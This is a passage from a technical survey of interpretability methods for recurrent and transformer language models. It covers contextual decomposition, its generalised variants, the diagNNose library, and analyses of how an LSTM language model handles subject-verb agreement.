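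The positive phrases in this test all came from negative reviews, and integrated gradients gave 87 per cent of them a negative score. Its phrase scores therefore mostly matched the sentiment of the whole review. Cell decomposition tended to score the negative phrases higher than the positive ones.

For the last test, Murdoch and colleagues searched the film reviews for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They calculated an interaction score for each phrase by subtracting the CD scores of the negation and of the words it negated from the CD score of the whole phrase. These scores separated negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative, and both groups lay towards the edges of the distribution of all interactions in short phrases. With leave one out, the only other method in the comparison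 that can produce interaction scores, the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero.

This suggests that the network had learned how negation works, rather than just a negative score for "not". However, the evidence is a plot without a summary statistic. The phrases also came from the training set, so the test doesn't show how the network handles negations it has never seen.

The inside part $\beta_T$ of the final hidden state can also serve as a vector for a phrase or an interaction. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over all occurrences of each one and looked for the nearest neighbours of each average. In examples they present as anecdotal, "not entertaining" was close to "not funny" and "not engaging", while "not bad" was close to "never dull".

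### Are word lists and phrase labels a fair standard?

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras et al., 2019) objects to using a logistic regression on single words as the standard in these comparisons. The regression ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use, so an accurate explanation of the LSTM may differ from the regression's coefficients. The paper extends the objection to phrases, because the phrase labels and the regression's phrase scores also ignore the rest of the sentence.

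The network may have learned to treat "favorite" as evidence of a bad review when it follows "used to be". A negative score would then describe the network correctly, even though a reader would call the word positive.

The objection weakens the comparison between methods more than it weakens the results for CD itself. CD is meant to isolate what a phrase contributes without its context, so the labels people give to phrases read in isolation are at least a relevant standard. Integrated gradients and leave one out measure a word's effect within its sentence, so their scores can differ from those labels without being wrong. Agreement with human labels can't prove that CD describes the network's computation. That would require tests where the right answer is known.

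The same paper also shows that word scores can reveal more about negation than "not interesting" suggests. Arras and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a bidirectional LSTM and averaged the word scores over 213 two-word phrases in which a positive word was negated and which the network classified as negative. The negation received 2.5 in favour of the negative class and the positive word received −1.4, so the positive word still counted against the negative prediction. These scores don't show whether the negation is negative by itself or only in combination with a positive word, which is the question an interaction score addresses.

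### Building a hierarchy of phrases

An analyst can't inspect every interaction between words. When Zhang and Nie (2020) expanded an LSTM's hidden state into separate terms, leaving out the intercepts, they counted 1 term after the first word, 12 after the second and 3,211 after the third (*Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition*). CD groups such terms into a single score per phrase, but a long review still contains hundreds of phrases.

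Singh and colleagues developed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) to select a small number of phrases and arrange them in a hierarchy. Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, sets out the same procedure:

1. Calculate the CD score of every word and put the words in a queue, with the highest scores first.
2. Take the groups at the top of the queue and add them to the hierarchy.
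3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word, and put the extended groups in the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the hierarchy includes every word.

The priority of an extended group is the change in score that the new word $w$ brings to the old group $S$:

$$\text{priority} = s(S \cup \{w\}) - s(S)$$

Singh and colleagues call this an interaction score, but the interaction score for negation also subtracts the new word's own score. In the invented example, extending "good" to "not good" changes the score by −0.60, of which −0.51 is interaction and −0.09 is the score of "not". A word with a high score of its own can therefore join a group early without interacting with it.

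For "not very good", ACD might first join "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase and then add "not", which makes the whole phrase negative. Singh and colleagues also used ACD to examine a mistake by an LSTM trained on the film reviews. In the hierarchy, "a great ensemble cast" had a positive score and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" had a negative one, but the two combined had a positive score, and the LSTM's prediction was also positive. Singh and colleagues infer that the network had learned an incorrect positive interaction between the two phrases. Simply adding the scores could also give a positive result if the positive score were larger in magnitude than the negative one, so the inference depends on the size of the scores as well as their signs.

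They tested ACD on eleven graduate students who had all taken a machine learning class. In the first test, the students had to identify the more accurate of two networks from explanations of their predictions. For the film reviews, one network had 85.8 per cent accuracy, and the other was a copy with a quarter of its weights shuffled, which reduced its accuracy to 79.8 per cent. Each question showed two reviews, one that only the first network classified correctly and one that only the second did, so the students couldn't identify the better network by counting correct answers.

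On film reviews, the students did better than chance only with ACD and with plain CD scores. ACD's advantage over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its advantage over plain CD was not. The experiment is therefore evidence that CD scores help people compare networks, but not that ACD's hierarchy improves on them.

In the second test, the students ranked four explanations of the same correct prediction by how much each made them trust the network. On film reviews, ACD ranked significantly better on average than every other method, including plain CD. But people can trust an inaccurate explanation, and the students had no way to check these explanations against the network's computation.

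### Extracting trees from a classifier

The hierarchy resembles the tree a linguist might draw for a sentence, with words grouped into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Zhang and Nie tested how closely the two match. They trained LSTMs with 50 and 500 hidden units on the film reviews, reaching 82.2 and 85.3 per cent accuracy respectively. They used a simplified version of ACD to extract a tree for each sentence of fewer than 20 words. Longer sentences took too long to process because the running time grows with the cube of the sentence length.

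The comparison used the Jaccard similarity of two trees, which is the number of phrases they share divided by the number of distinct phrases in the two trees combined, given here as a percentage.

| Trees | Similarity to parser's trees | Similarity to left-leaning trees |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.6 | 29.3 |
| From the 50-unit LSTM | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| From the 500-unit LSTM | 30.2 | 33.7 |

A left-leaning tree joins the first two words and then adds the others one at a time, in reading order. The extracted trees resembled left-leaning trees more than those from a standard grammatical parser. Their similarity to the parser's trees was only two or three points above chance.

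Zhang and Nie also trained new networks that combine words in the order given by a tree. With the parser's trees, the better of two designs classified 78.1 per cent of whole sentences correctly. Its accuracy was 63.3 per cent with the trees extracted from the 50-unit LSTM and 58.0 per cent with those from the 500-unit LSTM. The extracted trees were therefore no better as a guide to sentiment than to grammar.

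Part of the reason may be that a sentiment classifier needs to find opinions and what modifies them but can ignore much of a sentence's grammar. ACD also builds each tree outwards from the words with the strongest scores, so a neutral phrase such as "of the film" is unlikely to form early, even if the network processes it as a unit.

### Interaction and syntax in a language model

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, looked for syntax in a language model instead, and measured interactions directly without building trees. Their measure, decompositional interdependence (DI), compares the inside part for two words together with the sum of their separate inside parts:

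$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert \beta_{A \cup B} - (\beta_A + \beta_B) \rVert}{\lVert \beta_{A \cup B} \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. All three inside parts come from the hidden state at the later of the two words, which don't have to be adjacent. DI is 0 when the two contributions add up. It measures the relative size of an interaction but not its direction, so it doesn't show whether one word strengthens or reverses the other. If the single entry in the "not good" example were the whole vector, DI would be 0.51 / 0.12, or 4.25.

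Saphra and Lopez trained a one-layer LSTM with 400 units on Wikipedia text and ran it on English sentences annotated with links from each word to the word it grammatically depends on. The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the".

DI was higher for words that were close together in the text, and syntactically close words tend to be close in the text too. Saphra and Lopez therefore compared only pairs with the same number of words between them. They also separated words such as nouns and adjectives from words such as articles and prepositions, which are easier to predict. Within these groups, average DI still broadly fell as syntactic distance grew, most clearly for words far apart in the text.

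This doesn't contradict the result of Zhang and Nie. The tasks differ, and a relationship that holds on average over many pairs of words can be too weak to recover the correct tree for an individual sentence.

### How interactions develop during training

Saphra and Lopez also asked whether an LSTM learns long-distance connections by building on short sequences it already knows. They generated a corpus of a million random symbols and inserted a rule 1,000 times. Each insertion had an opening symbol, one of 100 fillers of fixed length, and a closing symbol. The opening and closing symbols act like "either" and "or". In one version of the corpus, each filler also appeared 1,000 times outside the rule, so the network could become familiar with it.

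With familiar fillers, the network learned to predict the closing symbol sooner. But the network never learned to predict it when the test used new, random fillers. From its predictions alone, the network seemed to have memorised whole sequences without learning the connection between the two symbols.

CD gave a different result. Saphra and Lopez put only the opening symbol in focus and converted its contribution to the logits into probabilities. These probabilities favoured the closing symbol even with new fillers, and the network trained on familiar fillers showed this effect earlier. DI between the opening symbol and the filler was also substantially higher in that network and rose during training. They conclude that the network had learned the connection between the two symbols, but in a way that depended on the familiar filler.

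They acknowledge another possible explanation for the faster learning. An unfamiliar filler causes large prediction errors, and correcting them can delay the network's learning of the rule. The evidence for building on short sequences therefore comes mainly from DI, which depends on how CD divides credit between a word and its interactions.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, show how much such choices can matter. They trained small LSTMs to recognise well-nested brackets with perfect accuracy, so a good method should find the strongest interactions between matching brackets. On a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance, one method based on Shapley values scored 0.555 when it replaced removed brackets with zeros and 1.000 when it replaced them with brackets of the other type. They did not test CD, which replaces no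 words but has its own rules for dividing credit.

*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions in transformers by replacing words with a padding symbol instead of splitting hidden states. It compared a model's output for the full text with its outputs when one word, the other word, or both were replaced. The models were GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Among pairs of words the same distance apart in the text, interaction was lower for words further apart in the grammar, wherever the relationship was statistically significant. Saphra and Lopez had found the same relationship in the LSTM. It was stronger in BERT than in GPT-2.

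Singhvi and colleagues also tested idioms, which Saphra and Lopez had expected to show high interaction because the meaning of a phrase like "piece of cake" doesn't follow from its words. In BERT, words within idioms interacted more than average at all the distances tested. In GPT-2, they did so mainly when they were further from each other and from the predicted word.

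## Generalised contextual decomposition for unidirectional language models

CD uses a fixed rule to decide which products of gates and content belong to the phrase in focus. In generalised contextual decomposition (GCD), Jumelet and colleagues let the analyst choose these products, called the interaction set, and analyse the same sentence again with a different set. They derived the equations for unidirectional LSTMs with one or more layers and applied them to the Gulordava network.

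### From one answer to a prediction at every word

A classifier's word scores form a list, but a language model predicts at every position, so its scores form a grid. Jumelet and colleagues plot this grid as a decomposition matrix, with a row for each input word and a column for each output word. For "The boys near the car greet", the entry in row "boys" and column "greet" is the contribution of "boys" to the logit of "greet" after the network has read "The boys near the car". About half of the matrix is empty, because a unidirectional network can't use words it hasn't read yet.

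The matrix has one more row, for the network's state before the first word. Murdoch and colleagues start from vectors of zeros, which contribute nothing. Jumelet and colleagues first feed the network a full stop and the end-of-sentence marker, and start from the resulting states. They say this gives the network a clean slate and better results than zeros. Because these states aren't zero, the decomposition has to account for them. GCD normally puts them in the outside part and starts the inside part at zero.

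The Gulordava network also has two layers, whereas Murdoch and colleagues' equations describe one. GCD adds each part of the first layer's hidden state to the matching part of the second layer's input. With the layer number in brackets, the second layer's forget gate is:

$$f_t^{(2)} = \sigma\big(\,[W_f\beta_t^{(1)} + V_f\beta_{t-1}^{(2)}] + [W_f\gamma_t^{(1)} + V_f\gamma_{t-1}^{(2)}] + b_f\,\big)$$

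The first bracket is the inside input and the second is the outside input. The first layer has an inside part at every position after the phrase, so it can keep passing the phrase's content to the second layer long after the phrase ends.

### What the fixed rule loses

In "The boys near the car greet", "boys" determines the form of the verb but not its position. A verb would be wrong straight after "near" or "the". The network uses the words in between to detect when a verb is possible, partly through their effect on the gates that control the information kept from "boys".

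If those words keep open the gate that preserves the plural, CD moves much of the plural information to the outside part. Jumelet and colleagues regard this as a loss of relevant information. But they also don't want to credit the phrase with every product it takes part in, since the context contributes to those products too.

As a compromise, generalised contextual decomposition counts the product of gate and content as inside when the phrase supplies the content and the context supplies the gate, but leaves it outside when the roles are reversed. The idea comes from a rule for LSTMs in layer-wise relevance propagation.

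It is reasonable to treat the two factors differently. A gate's value lies between 0 and 1, so the whole gate can weaken content or let it through, but can't turn a singular value into a plural one. The grammatical number therefore seems more likely to come from the word that contributed the content. This argument is less convincing if the network stores information in which gates it opens.

### Fifteen products and four interaction sets

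The cell update contains six products of the forget gate with the old cell and nine of the input gate with the candidate. The table shows which of these products belong to CD's original set and to each of the three sets that Jumelet and colleagues use. As before, $f^\beta$, $f^\gamma$ and $f^b$ are the shares of the forget gate's activation that come from the inside, the outside and the intercept. The superscripts mean the same for the input gate $i$ and the candidate $g$.

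| Product | CD | IN | INTERCEPT* | ¬INTERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f^\beta \odot \beta^c$ | in | in | in | in |
| $f^\gamma \odot \beta^c$ | out | in | in | in |
| $f^b \odot \beta^c$ | in | in | in | out |
| $f^\beta \odot \gamma^c$, $f^\gamma \odot \gamma^c$, $f^b \odot \gamma^c$ | out | out | out | out |
| $i^\beta \odot g^\beta$ | in | in | in | in |
| $i^\gamma \odot g^\beta$ | out | in | in | in |
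| $i^b \odot g^\beta$ | in | in | in | out |
| $i^\beta \odot g^b$ | in | in | in | out |
| $i^\gamma \odot g^b$ | out | out | out | out |
| $i^b \odot g^b$ | out | in during the phrase | in | out |
| $i^\beta \odot g^\gamma$, $i^\gamma \odot g^\gamma$, $i^b \odot g^\gamma$ | out | out | out | out |

IN is the set of products used to measure a phrase's contribution. It contains CD's five products and the two in which the context gates the phrase's content. It also contains the product of the two intercepts, but only while the network is reading the phrase, a condition taken from Singh and colleagues. For the convolutional and fully connected layers of other networks, Singh and colleagues divide the intercept itself between the inside and outside parts, in proportion to the absolute sizes of their inputs. With an inside input of 3 and an outside input of −1, the inside share is three quarters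 of the intercept.

INTERCEPT* has no phrase in focus, so all word vectors count as outside, and the inside part contains the initial states and whatever the intercepts add at each step. It is meant to isolate what the network would contribute regardless of the sentence, but the separation isn't complete, because the words still set the gates that scale this content. Jumelet and colleagues deliberately include the resulting products to account for how the sentence gates the intercepts. They also treat the initial states as part of the model's own bias, although the network produces these states by reading a full stop and an end marker.

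¬INTERCEPT removes every product with an intercept from the phrase's contribution. This shows how much the phrase depends on the intercepts in the gates and the candidate to get its content into the cell and keep it there.

An invented input step shows how much the sets can differ. Suppose the network is reading the phrase and the input gate is 0.8, with 0.1 from the phrase, 0.3 from the context and 0.4 from the intercept. The candidate is 0.3, with 0.5 from the phrase, −0.3 from the context and 0.1 from the intercept. The network writes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the cell. The inside part is 0.26 under CD, 0.45 under IN and 0.20 under ¬INTERCEPT, and the outside part is 0.24 minus the inside part.

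### The forget step under IN

All three products of the forget gate with the old inside part belong to IN, so the gate's shares recombine:

$$f^\beta \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f^\gamma \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f^b \odot \beta^c_{t-1} = f_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$$

The forget gate as a whole scales the phrase's content, and it scales the outside content by the same factor. The input product simplifies too, which gives the full update:

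$$\beta^c_t = f_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g^\beta + i^\beta \odot g^b + \underbrace{i^b \odot g^b}_{\text{only during the phrase}}$$

In the earlier forget step, the cell held 0.8 inside and −0.2 outside, and the gate was 0.5. CD gave an inside part of 0.705 and an outside part of −0.405. Under IN, the gate halves both parts, just as it halves the whole cell. The inside part becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the outside part becomes 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1.

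The two other cases from that example change more. The inside part is 0.8 before each step:

| Intercept | Later word's input | Whole gate | Inside under CD | Inside under IN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −20 | practically 0 | 0.705 | practically 0 |
| −2 | 4 | 0.881 | 0.095 | 0.705 |

In the second row, the later word has erased the cell, so IN no longer attributes any content to the phrase. In the third row, the later word keeps the gate open, so IN still credits the phrase with what it wrote, as in "The boy near the cars greets". IN is therefore better suited than CD to testing whether the subject's information reaches the verb. The drawback is that a compliment in a review would lose its score if later words erased it, even if the analyst wanted to know how much it contributed before that.

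GCD returns to averaging over all orders. Under IN, this does not change the forget product, because the shares add up to the same gate regardless. It still affects the input product and the sets that treat intercepts separately.

### The output gate

Murdoch and colleagues left the output gate whole. Jumelet and colleagues split it, with this equation for the hidden state's inside part:

$$\beta_t = (o^\beta + o^b) \odot \beta^c_t$$

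The equation omits the tanh that the LSTM first applies to the cell state. Taken literally, it would let a cell entry of 3 that lies entirely in $\beta^c_t$ contribute up to 3 to the hidden state, although the real contribution can't exceed 1. This is probably a notational slip. The published code of the diagNNose library divides the output of every activation function, including tanh, among its inputs. On that reading, the equation should have $L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t)$ in place of $\beta^c_t$.

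The equation also leaves out the context's share of the output gate, which fits poorly with the argument for IN. If the words before the verb determine when the subject's number should affect the output, the output gate is an obvious way for them to do so. In the earlier example, the phrase's share of the tanh was 0.6, and the current word opened the output gate from an intercept of −2 to a value of 0.881. If the gate is not decomposed, the phrase gets 0.528. Under the printed equation, averaged over all orders, it gets about 0.16, provided the intercept's share includes the sigmoid's value at zero, 0.5.

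If the analyst extended the IN rule to the output gate, the shares would recombine and the phrase would get 0.528 again. GCD would then treat this gate as Murdoch and colleagues did, but with a justification they lacked. The documentation of diagNNose's *attribute* module lists only one multiplication rule specific to GCD, and the program uses it at any gate where it multiplies two split values.

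### The diagNNose library

Earlier CD programs repeated a particular network's equations with two vectors in place of one, so a different network needed a new program. Jumelet (2020) describes a more general solution in *diagNNose* and calls it the first implementation of CD that doesn't depend on a fixed model structure. The library wraps the network's arrays in objects that hold both the ordinary value and the parts that add up to it. When the network performs an operation on such an object, the library computes the result and splits it into parts. It multiplies each part by a matrix separately, splits an activation function's output using Shapley values, and applies the GCD rule to products of two split values.

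The library can also extract a network's activations, set its initial state, train classifiers on its hidden states and test its grasp of grammar. It works with both LSTMs and transformers. It includes the agreement sentences of Lakretz and colleagues and the pronoun sentences of Jumelet and colleagues.

diagNNose simplifies the 2019 CD equations by carrying only two parts through the network, with no separate part for intercepts. In a run for a particular word, the intercepts go into the outside part. An extra run starts with an empty inside part and collects the intercepts there. Because a word's run doesn't separate products of phrase and intercept from products of phrase and context, this version can't reproduce all four interaction sets.

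The library can also compute a separate part for every word at once. These parts add up to the full logit, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of words. According to the documentation, the exact calculation quickly becomes infeasible above ten words. An analyst can instead have the program average over a random sample of orders.

CD's separate runs avoid that problem, but the words' scores need not add up to the output. Suppose three words contribute 1, 1 and −1 to a tanh, whose output is tanh(1) = 0.762. In a run for either of the first two words, the other two inputs cancel, so the word gets the entire 0.762. The third word gets −0.482 in its own run. The inside and outside parts sum to 0.762 in each run, but the three words' scores sum to 1.041. The entries in a column of a decomposition matrix therefore do not always sum to the logit, even though each entry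 comes from a run whose two parts do.

### Relative contribution and pruned prediction

Jumelet and colleagues read the results of GCD in two ways. The relative contribution of a phrase to an output word is the inside part of that word's logit divided by the whole logit, including the decoder's intercept:

$$\text{relative contribution} = \frac{(D\beta_t)_w}{(z_t)_w}$$

Here $w$ is the output word. If "boys" contributes 3 to a logit of 12 for "greet", its relative contribution is 0.25. Dividing by the logit makes contributions easier to average over sentences whose logits differ in size, and Jumelet and colleagues build their average matrices this way.

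It can mislead in a comparison between two output words. In the following invented case, the whole network and the phrase both favour "he", but the relative contribution is higher for "she":

| | "he" | "she" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole logit | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Inside part | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Relative contribution | 0.200 | 0.225 | −0.025 |

The raw difference better shows which pronoun the phrase favours. Probabilities depend on differences between logits, so an advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of "he" against "she" by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. The relative figures give the share of each pronoun's score that comes from the phrase. "She" has the lower total score, so a smaller contribution makes up a larger share of it. Jumelet and colleagues use the difference between relative contributions to measure how strongly a noun favours one pronoun over the other, so this problem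 could affect their results when the two logits are far apart.

The choice of zero point for the logits causes another problem. Adding 10 to every logit through the decoder's intercepts would leave all the probabilities unchanged, but the logits in the table would become 20 and 18, and both relative contributions would be 0.1. Adding 90 instead would give "he" the higher relative contribution. Which word has the higher relative contribution therefore depends on a constant that has no effect on the network's predictions. Relative contributions also become very large when a logit is close to zero and change sign when it is negative. For example, an inside part of 1 in a logit of −2 gives −0.5, even though the phrase raised the logit.

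The second reading, the pruned prediction, doesn't divide by anything. It passes only the inside part of the final hidden state to the decoder:

$$z_t^{\text{pruned}} = D\beta_t + b_d$$

The analyst then checks which of two words, such as "greet" and "greets", scores higher, and repeats this over a test set. Jumelet and colleagues reason that if the network bases the verb on the subject, accuracy should rise when they keep only the subject's part, because this removes any confusing information. If the network relies on the rest of the sentence, they expect no such rise.

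They also report the result without $b_d$, since the decoder's intercepts alone can determine the prediction in a close case. Suppose the subject contributes 1.5 to "greet" and 1.0 to "greets", and the intercepts are 0.2 and 1.0. With the intercepts, "greets" scores higher, at 2.0 to 1.7. Without them, "greet" does. In the pronoun example, the pruned prediction without intercepts is "he", which agrees with the raw difference.

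Pruning happens after the network has read everything up to the verb. Under IN, the gates at the words between subject and verb have already scaled the subject's contribution by then. High accuracy therefore means that the subject's content, as preserved by the rest of the sentence, favours the right verb.

### Does the choice of set decide the answer?

The main objection to GCD is that an analyst can change the result by changing the interaction set. In the forget step above, the inside part is 0.705 with CD's set and 0.4 with IN. With ¬INTERCEPT, it is −0.305 if the intercept's share of the gate includes the sigmoid's resting value of 0.5, and 0.095 if the context's share does. The network's computation is the same in each case, and the inside and outside parts always sum to the correct total.

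Jumelet and colleagues present the choice as a strength. They distinguish hypothesis-driven from data-driven research on neural networks. In hypothesis-driven research, researchers decide in advance what to look for, such as the subject's number, and often train a small classifier to find it in the hidden states. Jumelet and colleagues cite Giulianelli and colleagues, who did this for every layer and gate of an LSTM, and note that such work needs a lot of training and computation for a single linguistic pattern. Data-driven methods such as CD don't require a guess about what the network stores. GCD is meant to combine the two approaches by treating each interaction set as a different hypothesis about what belongs to the phrase.

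IN is a hypothesis only in a loose sense. It defines a quantity without predicting anything about it, so no result could show that IN is false. A result can still count against a claim stated in terms of a set, such as the claim that the content written by the subject is enough to select the right verb. It is therefore important to choose the set for a stated reason and before seeing the scores.

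Comparisons within one set are also easier to defend than single scores. If plural subjects get more credit than singular ones under IN, the network must process them differently in some way, because the same rule was applied to both. Another set might make the difference larger or hide it. Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, say that GCD's division of the interactions gives a more complete picture of what happens in the model. But CD already accounts for all fifteen products. GCD adds a way to check whether a conclusion still holds when some of them are assigned to the other part of the decomposition.

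Seven of the fifteen products are outside in all four sets, so the sets don't cover every possibility. One of the seven is the phrase's share of the forget gate times the old outside content, so IN, like CD, gives a word no credit for erasing earlier content. For example, if "boys" clears a preference for singular verbs from the cell, its score doesn't include how much this helps the plural. If the preference came from the intercepts or the initial states, the erasure would appear only under INTERCEPT*, as a smaller contribution from the intercepts.

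## Explaining subject-verb agreement

Jumelet and colleagues first applied GCD to subject-verb agreement in the Gulordava network. They used sentences that Lakretz and colleagues had generated to find where this network stores grammatical number. Two later studies analysed the same network with other attribution methods, so GCD's results can be compared with several other explanations of the same behaviour.

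### The test sentences

Lakretz and colleagues filled fixed templates with words from small pools, including 20 nouns, 15 verbs and 5 prepositions, chosen so that every combination would make sense. Jumelet and colleagues report results for three of the templates:

| Template | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The boy greets | The boys greet |
| nounPP | The boy near the car greets | The boys near the car greet |
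| namePP | The boy near Pat greets | The boys near Pat greet |

In the template names, PP stands for "prepositional phrase". The conditions within a template are labelled S for singular and P for plural, with the subject first. "The boy near the cars greets" is nounPP SP, and the condition PP has two plural nouns. In SP and PS, the second noun is an attractor. In SS and PP, the second noun has the same number as the subject and can help the network, although it is grammatically irrelevant. A name like "Pat" is always singular, so namePP has only the conditions SS and PS.

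Each condition has 600 sentences. Lakretz and colleagues left out relative clauses, such as "the boy that the girls like", because these contain a second case of agreement.

### What the contribution matrices show

All nounPP sentences have the same word order, so Jumelet and colleagues could average the decomposition matrices of all sentences in a condition, position by position. The last two columns of each average matrix are for the correct and wrong verb forms. Each of these columns shows which words contribute to the prediction of that form.

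In the PS condition, the plural subject makes the largest contribution to the correct verb. In SP, the singular subject contributes relatively little, and much of the logit comes from other parts of the input. The columns for the wrong verb show the same difference. The logit for a plural verb comes mainly from a plural noun, even when that noun is the attractor, while singular verbs also get strong contributions from words without number, such as "near" and "the".

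Some of these contributions may reflect how likely a verb is after "The boy near the cars", rather than whether that verb is singular or plural. Any word that signals an upcoming verb raises the logits of both "greets" and "greet". But the same words contribute less strongly to the plural form, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Changing the zero point of the logits changes all the relative contributions. But every entry in a column is divided by the same logit, so the word that contributes most stays the same as long as that logit remains positive. The finding that plural subjects contribute most in their column is therefore more reliable than any comparison of sizes between the two columns.

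### Predicting the verb from the subject alone

Pruned predictions avoid the problem with the zero point. Jumelet and colleagues computed them for the subject alone, under IN, and the table gives the accuracies in per cent:

| Condition | Full network | Subject only | Subject only, without decoder intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular | 100 | 73.3 | 91.3 |
| Simple, plural | 100 | 100 | 100 |
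| nounPP SS | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.7 |
| nounPP SP | 87.2 | 90.3 | 99.3 |
| nounPP PS | 92.0 | 100 | 100 |
| nounPP PP | 99.0 | 100 | 99.3 |
| namePP SS | 99.3 | 97.7 | 91.3 |
| namePP PS | 68.9 | 98.3 | 98.2 |

In nounPP PS, accuracy rises from 92.0 to 100 per cent. The subject's contribution to the cell therefore favours the correct verb in all of these sentences, and the network's mistakes come from something else it adds. This doesn't prove that the subject's number is responsible, because a contribution that favoured plural verbs after any noun would also score 100. But under the same rule, singular subjects favour singular verbs in 93.0 per cent of SS sentences and 90.3 per cent of SP sentences, so the subject's contribution does depend on number.

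The largest gain is in namePP PS, where pruning raises accuracy from 68.9 to 98.3 per cent. This suggests that after "The boys near Pat" the network still encodes the plural of "boys", but other contributions outweigh it. Pruning removes all of those contributions at once, so this test can't show whether the name causes the errors.

The results for singular subjects are less clear. When the subject is singular and the other noun is plural (SP), keeping only the subject removes the misleading noun, but accuracy rises by only 3.1 points. When both nouns are singular (SS), keeping only the subject removes a helpful noun, and accuracy falls by 6.2 points. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network's singular predictions rely partly on information from outside the subject.

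The decoder's intercepts are higher on average for plural verbs. Without them (last column), the subject alone gives the correct verb form in over 99 per cent of both SS and SP sentences. So a singular subject nearly always favours the singular verb, but sometimes too weakly to outweigh the intercepts. In the full network, other contributions make up the difference. The namePP SS condition doesn't fit this explanation, since removing the intercepts lowers its accuracy.

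The drop in the Simple condition, from 100 to 73.3 per cent, is the most striking figure in the table but the least secure, because it depends on how the activation shares are computed. Jumelet and colleagues originally put the intercept first in every order, as Murdoch and colleagues had done. With those shares, the subject alone predicts the singular verb in 100 per cent of Simple sentences, so the drop disappears. The drop in nounPP SS appears with both calculations (the original one gives 91.2 per cent), so it is better evidence that singular subjects need support.

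### Units that store number

Lakretz and colleagues had instead studied the network by ablation. They set the activation of each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and ran the agreement tests each time. Only two units, both in the second layer, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance in the difficult conditions when removed.

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects. Without it, accuracy falls from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent in nounPP PS and from 99.0 to 78.3 per cent in nounPP PP. Unit 988 matters for singular subjects, and removing it lowers accuracy in nounPP SP from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent. Neither ablation has much effect on Simple sentences.

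Other units must therefore carry number over short distances. Lakretz and colleagues found ten such units in the second layer. These units encode the number of the most recent noun and switch when an attractor appears. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten.

The two long-distance units need a signal for how long to keep the subject's number. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression model to predict from the hidden state how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence's grammatical structure. Unit 1150, which has one of the highest weights in this model, stays active from the subject to the verb, and then its activity drops abruptly. Its connections push the forget gates of units 776 and 988 open and their input gates shut, so an attractor can't easily overwrite the stored number.

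This mechanism supports the decision to use IN for agreement, because IN still credits the subject with the grammatical number that unit 1150 helps preserve. GCD alone wouldn't have revealed unit 1150, though, because it sums the effects of all units into one score.

Lakretz and colleagues also found that the long-distance units almost always favour the right verb, even when the full network predicts the wrong one. They suggest that the short-distance units interfere. This fits the pruned predictions well, since the subject's part scores 98.3 per cent on namePP PS while the full network scores 68.9.

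### Following number along paths

*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) examines which route the subject's grammatical number takes through the gates and states. The method builds on integrated gradients but isolates number from the rest of the noun's meaning.

They start with the average of the noun's singular and plural word vectors, which serves as a version of the noun without number. For "boys", this baseline lies halfway between "boy" and "boys". They move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual vector and measure how the difference $q$ between the logits of the correct and the wrong verb changes:

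$$\alpha = (x - x^0) \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial q}{\partial x}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the noun's vector, $x^0$ is the baseline, and the expectation is the average over the line between them.

The chain rule of calculus then splits the gradient into one term per path through the network. Each term is a product of the small effects along that path:

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \;\prod_{a \to b} \frac{\partial b}{\partial a}$$

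Each $a \to b$ is one step on the path, for example from a candidate to the cell state. A Simple sentence has 16 paths between gates and states, while a nounPP sentence has 6,946.

In every condition, the same kind of path has the largest positive share. It runs from the subject's vector through the first layer's candidate, cell state and hidden state to the second layer's candidate and cell state. There it passes from one cell state to the next until the network predicts the verb.

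This path is mathematically close to IN. The direct effect of one cell state on the next is the forget gate, because $c_t$ contains $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$. If a unit's gate is 0.9 at each of the words "near", "the" and "car", the path keeps $0.9^3$, or about 73 per cent, of the subject's effect on that unit. IN multiplies the subject's inside part by the same gates.

This primary path carries 47 per cent of the positive attribution in Simple sentences with a singular subject and 33 per cent in those with a plural one. In nounPP sentences, it carries 10 per cent for singular subjects and 5 per cent for plural ones. These are large shares for one path among thousands, but the other paths still carry 90 to 95 per cent of the positive attribution in nounPP sentences. Lu and colleagues nevertheless call the other paths' overall contribution insignificant in comparison. Negative attribution may cancel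 much of the other paths' positive attribution, but they don't report how much remains.

An attractor's number travels along the same kind of path, where it counts against the correct verb. The share of the subject's path stays at 0.10 in both SS and SP, and at 0.05 in both PS and PP. On this account, too, the network makes a mistake because the attractor outweighs the subject, not because the network has lost the subject's number.

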